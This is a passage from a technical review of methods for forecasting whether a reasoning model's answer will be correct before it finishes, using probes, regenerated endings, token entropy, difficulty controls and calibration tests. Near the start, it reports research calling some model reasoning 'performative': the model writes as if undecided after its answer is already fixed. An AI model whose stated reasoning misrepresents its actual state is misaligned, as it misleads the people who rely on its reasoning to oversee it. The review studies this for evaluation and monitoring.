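| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on easy questions performative because the model keeps writing as if undecided when its answer is already fixed. In one trace, the probe gave one option a probability over 90% from the first step, while DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. Some of the gap on easy questions comes from the instructions, which didn't allow the reader to solve the questions itself. A strong reader could have predicted many of the answers that way. The gap therefore shows that the text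 had not yet revealed the answer, but the remaining reasoning may still have been useful, since the model might have been checking an answer it could still have changed.

That happened in another trace, on a question about Python 3. The probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

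None of the three methods predicts whether the model's answer is right. The probe's confidence might still be a guide to correctness, but only a comparison with the answer key can establish that. Boppana and colleagues made one when they tested stopping early. Taking the probe's answer once its confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. (The abstract gives a saving of up to 80%.)

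They also counted instances of backtracking, reconsideration and stated sudden realisation in the traces. These occurred 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, compared with 0.045 in the others. But they did not consistently occur near changes in the probe's prediction. The frequency of words like "wait" may therefore be informative about a whole trace, even if the words don't mark where the answer changes.

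For smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the probes needed more of the trace to predict the answer. Forced answers did worse than probes for these models, and with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The drop may be due to ending the reasoning abruptly, which is unlike anything in the models' usual output.

### Regenerating the end of a trace

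A rollout rate requires an answer key, but an operator without one can still see whether a new continuation reaches the same answer as the original. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each finished trace after 75% of its tokens and generated the rest again. They tested five reasoning models with 9 to 120 billion parameters on three mathematics competitions and a set of difficult science problems, FrontierScience-Olympiad. Correct answers returned more often than wrong ones for every model on every benchmark. The rates for GPT-OSS-120B were:

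| Problems | Correct answers that returned | Wrong answers that returned |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| HMMT 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% |

With one regeneration, the answer either returns or doesn't, and the AUROC follows directly from the two rates. If correct answers return with probability r_C and wrong ones with probability r_W, then counting ties as half,

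$$\mathrm{AUROC}=r_C(1-r_W)+\tfrac12\left[r_Cr_W+(1-r_C)(1-r_W)\right]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(r_C-r_W).$$

This gives 0.72 for the science problems. At those rates, a trace's chance of being right rises from 50% to 75% if its answer returns and falls to 30% if it doesn't. The method is less useful for spotting errors on AIME, because well over half the wrong answers return.

Iwase and colleagues use the signal to weight votes. In their strongest version, an answer that returns gets eight times the weight of one that appears only in the original or only in the new ending. To see why this can rescue a correct answer that is in the minority, consider a problem with only two possible answers, of which the model gives the correct one with probability π. When the original and the new ending disagree, each answer gets the same small weight, so these votes cancel. The correct answer wins in the long run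 if it returns more often overall than the wrong one, that is, if π·r_C > (1 − π)·r_W, or

$$\pi>\frac{r_W}{r_C+r_W}.$$

The rates for the science problems give a threshold of 25%, whereas ordinary majority voting requires more than 50%. This is only an illustration, because real problems have many possible wrong answers and the rates vary between problems.

Weighted voting achieved 99% of majority voting's full improvement over a single attempt with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, and at best 21 times fewer, counting the regenerated text. The largest saving, for GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, depends heavily on the 99% target. The model solved 33.8% of these problems in one attempt, and majority voting leveled off at 50.0%. Majority voting needed 107,000 tokens to achieve 90% of that gain and 2.5 million to achieve 99%, a difference of only about 1.5 points in accuracy. Weighted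 voting needed roughly half as many tokens at 90% and 21 times fewer at 99%. For Nemotron3-30B on AIME, where a single attempt already succeeded 90% of the time, weighted voting used more tokens than majority voting.

Prefix consistency is a way to evaluate finished answers, so an operator can't use it alone to get a warning partway through a trace. One could extend the idea by sampling several continuations from an unfinished prefix and checking whether they agree, but this would require the full compute of rollouts.

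### Token confidence and entropy

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities the model computes anyway. If the model gives token v the probability p_t(v) at position t, the entropy there is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.056.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which can have little to do with uncertainty about the answer. At the end of the running example, a model that has just written "25 + 6 =" is almost certain to write 31, so entropy is low even though V is close to zero. The choice between "so" and "then" at the start of a sentence has high entropy but usually doesn't affect the answer.

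Entropy separates correct from incorrect solutions in some settings. In *LoopCD* (2026), incorrect solutions to grade-school problems generally had higher entropy than correct ones. *ERR+* (2026) reports that the running average of entropy falls more sharply in correct traces on several mathematics benchmarks. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, however, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) shows it falling at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions by two Qwen models. The entropy of a single token is especially noisy, so work reviewed in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over a window or uses the entropy of the first answer token. If the reasoning is unfinished, the second method requires forcing the model to answer.

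Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, score each response by the share of its tokens whose log probability is above the response's average. If four tokens have log probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −2, the average is −0.575 and three of the four are above it, so the score is 0.75. For two Qwen models, the highest-scoring quarter of responses had 31.4% higher accuracy and used 57% fewer tokens than the lowest-scoring quarter. But easy questions tend to produce short, correct responses, and the comparison does not appear to separate this effect from differences between responses to the same question.

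Iwase and colleagues removed that effect by computing the AUROC within each problem and then averaging across problems. In the next table, self-certainty and tail confidence are both computed from token probabilities, but tail confidence uses only the tokens near the end of the trace. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when it rates its own answer.

| Signal | GPT-OSS-120B, science | GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | Ministral3-14B, science | Ministral3-14B, HMMT |
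|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.719 | 0.698 | 0.652 | 0.712 |
| Self-certainty | 0.570 | 0.664 | 0.318 | 0.359 |
| Tail confidence | 0.565 | 0.728 | 0.349 | 0.404 |
| P(True) | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.469 | 0.454 |

For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, tail confidence does better than prefix consistency and requires no extra text. On the science problems, it is only slightly better than chance. For Ministral3-14B, both token-probability signals have AUROCs well below 0.5, so more confident traces were more often wrong. Reversing self-certainty on the science problems would give an AUROC of 0.682, higher than that of prefix consistency, but an operator would have to know in advance to reverse it.

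The link between entropy and correctness can change direction even for a single model. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), Gemma 4 answered questions about images either directly or through software that let it use tools. When it answered directly, its wrong traces tended to be long and low in entropy, but in one of the tool-using set-ups they had higher entropy than correct ones. Collecting token probabilities takes no extra computation, but an operator needs graded traces from the same model and set-up to interpret them.

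## Testing whether a predictor sees more than a hard question

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems once each. It solves 90% of the 60 easy problems and 30% of the 40 hard ones.

| Problems | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 54 | 6 |
| 40 hard | 12 | 28 |

A predictor that ignores the reasoning gives every easy problem 0.9 and every hard problem 0.3. There are 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace. In 54 × 28 = 1,512 of them, the correct trace is on an easy problem and the incorrect one on a hard problem, so the predictor orders them properly. In 54 × 6 + 12 × 28 = 660 pairs the two problems are equally hard and the scores tie. In the other 72 the order is wrong. Counting ties as half,

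$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1512+\tfrac12\cdot 660}{2244}\approx 0.82.$$

This predictor is also perfectly calibrated, and its forecast equals V before the reasoning begins, but the forecast never changes after that. In the running example, V fell from about 0.75 to 0.19 when the trace made a sign error, and this predictor's forecast would have stayed the same. It can help an operator decide which problems to give more attempts, but not which of several attempts at one problem to keep.

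### How difficulty dominates the usual score

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the ordinary, pooled AUROC according to whether the two traces in a pair attempt the same problem:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda A_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{between}},$$

where λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from a single problem. With one trace per problem λ is zero, so a pooled AUROC, however high, can't by itself show that the predictor responds to the attempt.

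Sampling more traces per problem hardly changes this. If the model attempts each of the 100 problems ten times at the same success rates, an easy problem gives 9 × 1 = 9 pairs and a hard one gives 3 × 7 = 21. In total, 1,380 of the 224,400 pairs, or 0.6%, come from the same problem. Raising the within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would therefore lift the pooled figure by only 0.003 if the comparisons between problems stayed the same.

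Real data look much the same. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured token confidence in five reasoning models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Its best-performing score is the gap in log probability between the most probable and twentieth most probable tokens, averaged over the trace. When a correct trace was paired with an incorrect one, this score ranked the correct trace higher in 80.1% of pairs from different questions, but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Because 99% of all pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the figure for those pairs alone.

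Bulut also tested a predictor that doesn't read the reasoning. It scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces by the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Its AUROC was 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. The published probes that Bulut reviews have reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.

One of those results comes from *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), whose probe has an AUROC of about 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut rebuilt the probe on public data with 256 traces for each of 128 mathematics problems, from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The pooled AUROC was 0.849 after four tokens but fell to 0.59 by the 16th. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496 after four tokens, and it stayed close to chance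 at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens. The most likely explanation is that the first few hidden states still contain information about the problem, which fades as the model writes.

A probe trained across problems might fail to learn a signal that exists within individual problems, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-problem AUROC was 0.49 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Probes trained separately on each problem did well on only three of the 22 problems, all of which had few failed traces. In two of those three, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered with little reasoning. The early hidden states therefore contain some information about the attempt, but very little on average.

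Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that confidence over the opening tokens ranked questions by difficulty but was close to chance at distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. This within-question signal strengthened towards the end, and confidence in the final answer's tokens had a within-question AUROC of 0.633. The forecast is therefore least informative about an attempt when stopping it would save the most computation.

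Research on agents, models that carry out a task by acting and reading the results, supports the same conclusion. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, compared runs of the same model on the same task. For three Llama models, AUROC was 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. Some of that rise could come from short runs dropping out of the sample, but AUROC also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. For a stronger model on another set of tasks, it stayed at chance throughout. In a comparison of 17 models, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. A predictor that works on a small research model may therefore not work on a frontier model.

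When a test pools runs from different models, a predictor can score above chance by detecting which model produced each run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) used single runs by seven models on 500 software issues. Issue difficulty, estimated from how often 16 other models failed, had a pooled AUROC of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the run. Between runs on the same issue, those predictors scored 0.60 to 0.61, but this largely reflected which model was running. They scored 0.68 to 0.69 when the generally weaker model failed and the stronger one succeeded, and 0.42, which is below chance, when the reverse happened. A within-question comparison therefore has to hold the model fixed as well as the question.

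### Length

Hard problems tend to produce long traces and many failures, so a predictor can also score well by counting tokens. In one of the agent data sets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, three measures of a trace's length so far beat the best linear probe on hidden states by 0.03 to 0.09 in pooled AUROC. Within a task, the same measures had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. The probe had no length feature, but it could still use length because the hidden states encoded it almost perfectly.

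Length can help predict correctness even among traces for the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, generated 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness. For most of the models, shorter traces were more often right, especially on harder mathematics questions. The share of steps in abandoned approaches was a more consistent predictor than length and was related to correctness in all ten models.

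Both of those measurements need the finished trace. The final length is unknown while a trace is still in progress, but a test can accidentally reveal it by cutting every trace at, say, 25% of its length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published predictor and tested it with that cut. It had an AUROC of 0.630, compared with 0.566 when they cut after a fixed number of turns that revealed about as much of the trace. Predicting from final length alone gave 0.614.

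*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88 across three model sizes after 20% of the trace, and 0.80 to 0.88 after 64 tokens. A cut at 64 tokens doesn't reveal how long the full trace is, so leaked length can't explain the result. Question difficulty still could, because most questions had either three correct traces or three incorrect ones. The test questions were absent from the training data, but a new hard question can resemble an old one.

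### Kirin's test of Ouro-RLTT

The November 2026 version of Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is a good example of a careful test, partly because it corrects earlier versions. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. A linear probe reads three of those layers on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the reasoning so far, for a total of 24,576 numbers.

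The questions are synthetic logic puzzles. Each lists some facts and rules, and the task is to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A program works out the right answer, and the number of rule applications in the proof measures the puzzle's difficulty exactly.

Kirin generated four answers to each of 599 new puzzles and cut them off after 48 tokens. This was the longest cutoff tested at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, and it was chosen without using the labels. Answers that had already stated a conclusion were excluded. On the remaining 412 held-out answers, 45 of which were wrong, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. The difference was 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365).

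However, proof depth and prompt length, which describe only the question, already predicted whether these answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore generated answers to 1,164 more puzzles, all at the two deepest levels, and committed to the analysis before generating them. This time the baseline included six facts about the question, such as its proof depth and number of rules.

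| Input | AUROC on the 1,164 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Simple facts about the question, combined with token confidence, predict about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to this baseline improves prediction by 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The result is borderline, since the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 versions when Kirin varied how the software divided the questions for cross-validation. The baseline is also strict, because one of its six facts is which option is correct. An operator would never have that fact, but including it is a fair control because the hidden states contain it too.

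Comparing answers to the same question gives a much clearer result. Among 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty can't explain the probe's result, because it is identical for both answers in a pair.

The probe may be detecting haste. Over all 237 such pairs, including those from the training puzzles, the wrong answer was stated earlier than the right one in 185. The probe ordered 76% of those 185 pairs correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs. The link between early answers and wrong ones runs against Feng and colleagues' finding that shorter traces were more often right. Whether speed is a good or bad sign evidently depends on the model and the task.

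The signal can also be detected without access to activations. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model, to make the same prediction using only the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Its AUROC was 0.770 on the 599 puzzles and 0.701 on the 1,164, slightly above the probe both times, and it ordered 72% of the 73 pairs correctly. But some answers state more than one conclusion, and when Kirin labelled the 599-puzzle set by the first conclusion instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 while the probe's was 0.777. Only 29 held-out answers were wrong under those labels, so neither figure is very stable.

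The result has not yet been replicated in other settings. On GSM8K the model is right about 95% of the time, so only 93 of 2,000 problems had both right and wrong answers. The probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval from 45% to 61%. On the logic puzzles with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the checkpoint from which Ouro-RLTT was trained, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval from 46% to 67%. Kirin rightly calls both results unresolved, since each interval is consistent with either chance or a modest real signal.

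Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps decide which answers to trust once all four are complete. The probe added nothing measurable beyond the answers' agreement, length and confidence and the question features, so its advantage is that it is available sooner.

### Four leaks

Earlier versions of Kirin's test used all the text before the line that announces the final answer, and treated the result as a prediction made before the answer. An audit of 1,557 answers found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning. In one, the model concludes that a valve must be closed, so the statement is true, and then writes its final line. A probe given such text may be checking an answer the model has already stated instead of predicting whether it will reach a correct one.

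On GSM8K, Kirin tried to prevent this by cutting the text at the first appearance of the reference number, if that came before the final line. But a correct solution contains that number and a wrong one often doesn't, so where the text stops depends on whether the solution is correct, and a predictor can learn from that.

*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the earliest point at which a trace states the correct answer. On AIME it searches for the reference integer, and on other tasks it has a second model read the trace, with instructions not to solve the problem. This is a sensible way to find when the right answer appears, but using it to decide where to cut traces would also leak the correctness label, because many incorrect traces have no such point. A detector used for cutting has to flag any stated answer, right or wrong.

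Token limits caused a different problem in Kirin's original GSM8K test, which stopped each answer at 224 tokens and counted 60.6% of answers as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could parse were correct. Across 2,400 answers, four for each of 600 problems, the original procedure marked 747 right answers as wrong. As with the 512-token cap that Afzal and colleagues used, such labels partly reflect length instead of correctness. If the deployed model has the same limit, running out of tokens is a real failure and belongs in V, but the result is then weak evidence about errors in reasoning.

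The remaining leak came from an earlier paper on the same model. Kirin had built several examples from each source item and then split the examples at random, so some training examples came from the same source items as test examples. Splitting by source item instead prevents this.

Kirin also found a fault in a baseline probe that combined hidden states with surface features. It compressed them together, and the handful of surface features kept only about 0.01% of the weight among 24,576 hidden inputs. Comparing "hidden states" with "both" therefore effectively compared hidden states with themselves. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the surface features afterwards fixes this.

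### A test protocol

1. Split by problem, as when building a probe, and keep all rewordings of a problem on the same side. Choose the cut, like the layer, without the test problems.

2. Remove stated answers. Cut at a fixed number of tokens, chosen without the labels, and drop any trace that has already given an answer in any format. Read a sample by hand: Kirin's detector missed answers in bold type, which affected 15 of the 599-puzzle set's answers, though removing them made no difference to the conclusion. Use the token limit that the deployed model will have.

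3. Compare with length, difficulty and a text-only model. Length here means tokens so far. Good measures of difficulty are the success rate over a separate set of attempts, or a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success better than prompt length or word frequencies did. Avoid using the other attempts in the test set for this in a within-question comparison. If nine of ten traces are correct, each correct one gets 8/9 and the incorrect one gets 9/9, which is backwards. Then add the predictor to the full baseline and report the gain. It helps to decide beforehand how large a gain would count: Subhnil and colleagues required 0.05, which their 8-billion-parameter model's probe missed with 0.81 against 0.77 for a classifier of text features.

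The gain in Brier score is also worth reporting, because a predictor can get better at ranking runs without giving more accurate probabilities. In one agent data set, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted each run's outcome from how often the same model had failed the same task before. Adding features of the complete run raised AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923 but left the Brier score at 0.103.

4. Compare within questions, using traces from a single policy. Only problems with both outcomes count, and a problem that the policy solves with probability p supplies both in k attempts with probability 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.9 that is 34% for four attempts and 81% for sixteen, so with four attempts each it takes about 300 problems to get 100 usable ones. State whether the average gives equal weight to problems or to pairs, because hard and easy problems supply different numbers of pairs.

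5. Report intervals, and compute them by resampling whole problems, since traces of one problem are not independent. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does this 2,000 times and scores every method on the same resamples, which makes differences between methods easier to detect. A result near 0.5 also needs a statement of what the test could have found. With 142 usable tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could rule out a within-task AUROC above about 0.55 for their probe, but not one of 0.53.

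## Calibration as the prefix grows

An ideal predictor would return V at every prefix. Because V is a martingale, its expected next value equals its current value, so these forecasts would have no predictable trend. The table covers all traces that pass through prefix 2 of the running example. A quarter of them go on to make the sign error.

| Point in the trace | V | Average V | Expected Brier score | AUROC |
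|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 2 | 0.75 for every trace | 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| One step later | 15/16 for three quarters, 3/16 for one quarter | 0.75 | 0.082 | 0.875 |
| Final answer | 1 for three quarters, 0 for one quarter | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

The forecasts in all three rows are perfectly calibrated. One step after prefix 2, for instance, exactly 15/16 of the traces with a forecast of 15/16 succeed. The expected Brier score still falls, because the later forecasts are closer to 0 or 1.

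This happens with any martingale. Let V′ be the value one step later. Since V′ averages V, the mean of V′² is V² plus the mean squared movement, and rearranging gives

$$V(1-V)=E[V'(1-V')]+E[(V'-V)^2].$$

The left side is the expected Brier score now, and the first term on the right is the expected Brier score one step later. Because the squared movement can't be negative, the expected score can't rise. In the example, 0.1875 = 0.0820 + 0.1055. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), a paper on how people update their beliefs, states the same result as an equality between expected movement and expected reduction in uncertainty. It credits the result to Augenblick and Rabin.

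A Brier score of 0.19 can therefore be perfect at an early prefix, while 0.10 can be poor near the end. The equality also limits how much forecasts should move. From prefix 2 to the final answer, the squared movements must sum to 0.1875 on average across traces. A single trace can exceed that, but if a predictor's forecasts swing from 0.75 to 0.35 and back on most traces, those two swings alone add 0.32 each time, so much of the movement must be noise or overreaction.

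### Testing for predictable drift

The success rate of a fixed set of traces is the same at every depth, so the average of calibrated forecasts must be too. Suppose a predictor's forecasts average 0.80 at 1,000 tokens and 0.55 at 10,000 tokens on the same traces. At least one of those averages must be wrong by 0.125 or more, and an operator can detect this without an answer key. The second average must include the last forecast for each trace that finishes between the two depths, because dropping those traces would change the set.

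A flat average can still hide high forecasts that drift down and low ones that drift up. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for drift of this kind in the beliefs that language models express while they reason. They fit the regression

$$\Delta b=\beta_0+\beta_1 b+\varepsilon,$$

where b is the belief before a reasoning step, as a probability, and Δb is the change over that step. The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero if the beliefs are a martingale. With a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 will on average change by 0.05 more per step than a belief of 0.3, so beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean.

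The beliefs come from GPT-4o, which read each step and rated how strongly the text favoured a proposition. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human raters. He and colleagues tested six models with three kinds of instructions on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 set-ups that used ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinions and 0.086 for paper acceptance.

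He and colleagues call this entrenchment, meaning that models favour their existing view regardless of the evidence. A positive slope could also arise if models' initial estimates are too cautious and their later ones match the evidence. Their accuracy results are some evidence for entrenchment, since set-ups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. The method also works with a predictor's forecasts of correctness in place of beliefs, but the results need careful interpretation for several reasons.

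Forecasts can drift even when the slope is zero. For example, if every forecast rises by 0.1, the whole drift appears in the intercept β₀, so both coefficients need checking. A predictor that always returns the same number passes both checks until the outcome arrives, and so does the difficulty-only predictor from the previous section, whose forecasts don't depend on the reasoning.

Measurement noise biases the slope downward. Random error in the first reading also enters the change, with the opposite sign, so a reading that is too high by chance tends to precede a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that this noise makes a rational agent appear to overreact on both the slope and the excess-movement test. If V has a standard deviation of 0.2 across prefixes and estimating it from rollouts adds independent noise with a standard deviation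 of 0.1, the slope will be about −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2 even though V itself has no drift. Independent noise in GPT-4o's ratings would also have pushed the slopes down, which makes the 51 positive results more convincing.

Lost information can also cause drift. In the earlier example, the model solves 60 easy problems 90% of the time and 40 hard ones 30% of the time. A probe might return 0.9 for easy problems and 0.3 for hard ones after four tokens, but return 0.66 for every trace after 16 tokens because it can no longer distinguish the two groups. Its forecasts are calibrated at both depths, because 66% of all the traces succeed, yet every change is predictable from the earlier forecast. Giving the later predictor the earlier forecast as an input would fix this.

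*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measures drift directly from models' probabilities over multiple-choice answers and finds it concentrated near the start of the answer path. An average over all depths would partly hide this pattern.

### Why measured AUROC can fall

On a fixed set of traces, the AUROC of V can't fall as the prefix grows, apart from sampling error, because a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one. Published curves often fall, and one common reason is that the set of traces changes. Suppose all the easy traces in the example finish within 5,000 tokens and all the hard ones run longer. After 5,000 tokens, only hard problems remain, all with a forecast of 0.3, so the difficulty-only predictor's AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.5 and its average Brier score rises from 0.138 to 0.21. Its forecasts haven't changed, and it is perfectly calibrated at both points.

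Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (November 2025) reports such a decline. David had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempt 750 easy and 750 hard problems from the MATH collection, always choosing the most probable token. At ten points up to 512 tokens, a linear probe used the last layer's hidden states at the four most recent tokens to predict whether the answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens, stayed around 0.8 past 100 tokens, and then declined. The number of traces fell from 1,500 at four tokens to 566 at 512.

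David's explanation is that the easy problems had finished, which left a harder and more uniform set. The results by difficulty partly support this. At four tokens, the AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, both below the pooled 0.84, so some of the early score came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The drop may also be partly due to information about the question fading as the trace grows. In Bulut's rebuild of the probe, the AUROC had already dropped sharply by the 16th token, too early for many traces to have finished.

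A more serious problem is that David capped generation at 512 tokens, which left the 566 traces that reached the limit no room for a final answer. David doesn't explain how these traces were labelled. The reported success rates, 85.1% on easy problems and 32.1% on hard ones, amount to about 879 correct traces and 621 incorrect ones. If the grader marked every capped trace wrong, capped traces would make up 91% of the failures. If it accepted answers stated earlier in the reasoning, the share would be smaller.

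If most failures are capped traces, the probe mostly predicted whether the model would need more than 512 tokens. As with Kirin's truncated GSM8K answers, that would be weak evidence about errors in reasoning. The AUROC at 512 tokens would also mean little, since almost every remaining trace would have the label 0. Regenerating the traces with a much higher limit would settle the question.

### Reporting calibration at each depth

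A calibration figure pooled across prefix lengths can hide large errors that cancel. Suppose a predictor makes many forecasts of 0.7, half at 1,000 tokens and half at 10,000. If 85% of the traces in the first group succeed and 55% in the second do, 70% succeed overall and the pooled ECE is zero. But an operator who acts at 10,000 tokens relies on a forecast that is 15 points too high.

A useful report therefore gives the following at each of several fixed token counts:

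- the number of traces still running, and their success rate
- the average forecast for those traces
- the ECE and Brier score, with intervals from resampling whole problems
- the AUROC on the traces still running, and separately on a fixed set of long traces.

Calibration at a given prefix length should be measured on every trace still running at that length, because these are the traces an operator will face. A fixed set of traces shows whether the predictor improves with more reasoning, but operators shouldn't use its success rates as probabilities, because it selects traces by their eventual length.

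ECE also rises as the sample shrinks, even for a perfectly calibrated predictor, because chance differences between each bin's success rate and its average forecast tend to be larger when the bin holds fewer traces. With ten equal bins and probabilities near 0.5, the expected ECE of such a predictor is about 0.03 with 1,500 traces and 0.05 with 566. A small rise in ECE with depth may therefore be due only to the smaller sample.

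### Why process reward models overestimate

Park and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to calibrate forecasts partway through a trace. They took 500 problems from the MATH training set and sampled eight traces for each. They then sampled eight rollouts from the prefix ending at each step of each trace, using a temperature of 0.7 (a moderate level of randomness), and recorded the share that succeeded. With 20 steps per trace, which they describe as typical, this takes about 640,000 rollouts for each policy. They did this for six policies, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

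They then compared these rates with the scores of existing PRMs, mainly a 7-billion-parameter one from the Qwen family. The scores were usually too high. For R1-Qwen-7B, one of the two models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the ECE was 0.11 on MATH500 and 0.51 on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. On AIME, overestimates accounted for 97% of the squared error.

This is partly because the PRM reads only the text, so it gives the same score whether a strong or a weak policy will continue. Another likely reason is that validity scores start high regardless of the problem's difficulty. When Park and colleagues used the uncalibrated scores of MATH500 questions, before any reasoning, to decide how many attempts to make, the average was 1.04 attempts per question for every policy, including one that solves only 23% of the problems in a single attempt.

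The standard remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling. If a PRM computes scores ℓ_good and ℓ_bad for a prefix, its probability becomes

$$\hat r=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{good}}-\ell_{\text{bad}}}{T}\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function from before and T is one number chosen on validation data. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. But no positive T can take it below 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a forecast of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1.

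Isotonic regression and histogram binning are more flexible and can map a score of 0.9 to any value, but they assign the same value to every prefix with that score. If those prefixes succeed 80% of the time on MATH and 10% on AIME, no function of the score alone can give the right probability for both. Park and colleagues found that all three methods often helped with the weakest policies, whose success the PRM overestimated almost everywhere, but generally failed on AIME.

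### Quantile regression

Park and colleagues instead retrained a small part of the PRM for each policy, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the reasoning as well as the original score. For each prefix, the retrained model estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. Among prefixes the model can't tell apart, the true rate should fall below the 10% quantile only 10% of the time.

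For a quantile level β, a predicted quantile r and an observed rollout rate p, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\,p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\,r-p).$$

At β = 0.1, the loss for an overestimate is nine times the loss for an underestimate of the same size. Raising r slightly increases the loss by 0.9 per unit for every prefix whose rate is below r and reduces it by 0.1 per unit for every prefix whose rate is above r. These effects balance when 10% of the rates are below r, which makes r the 10% quantile.

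The table gives the ECE before and after retraining, using the median as the forecast afterwards.

| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
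| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

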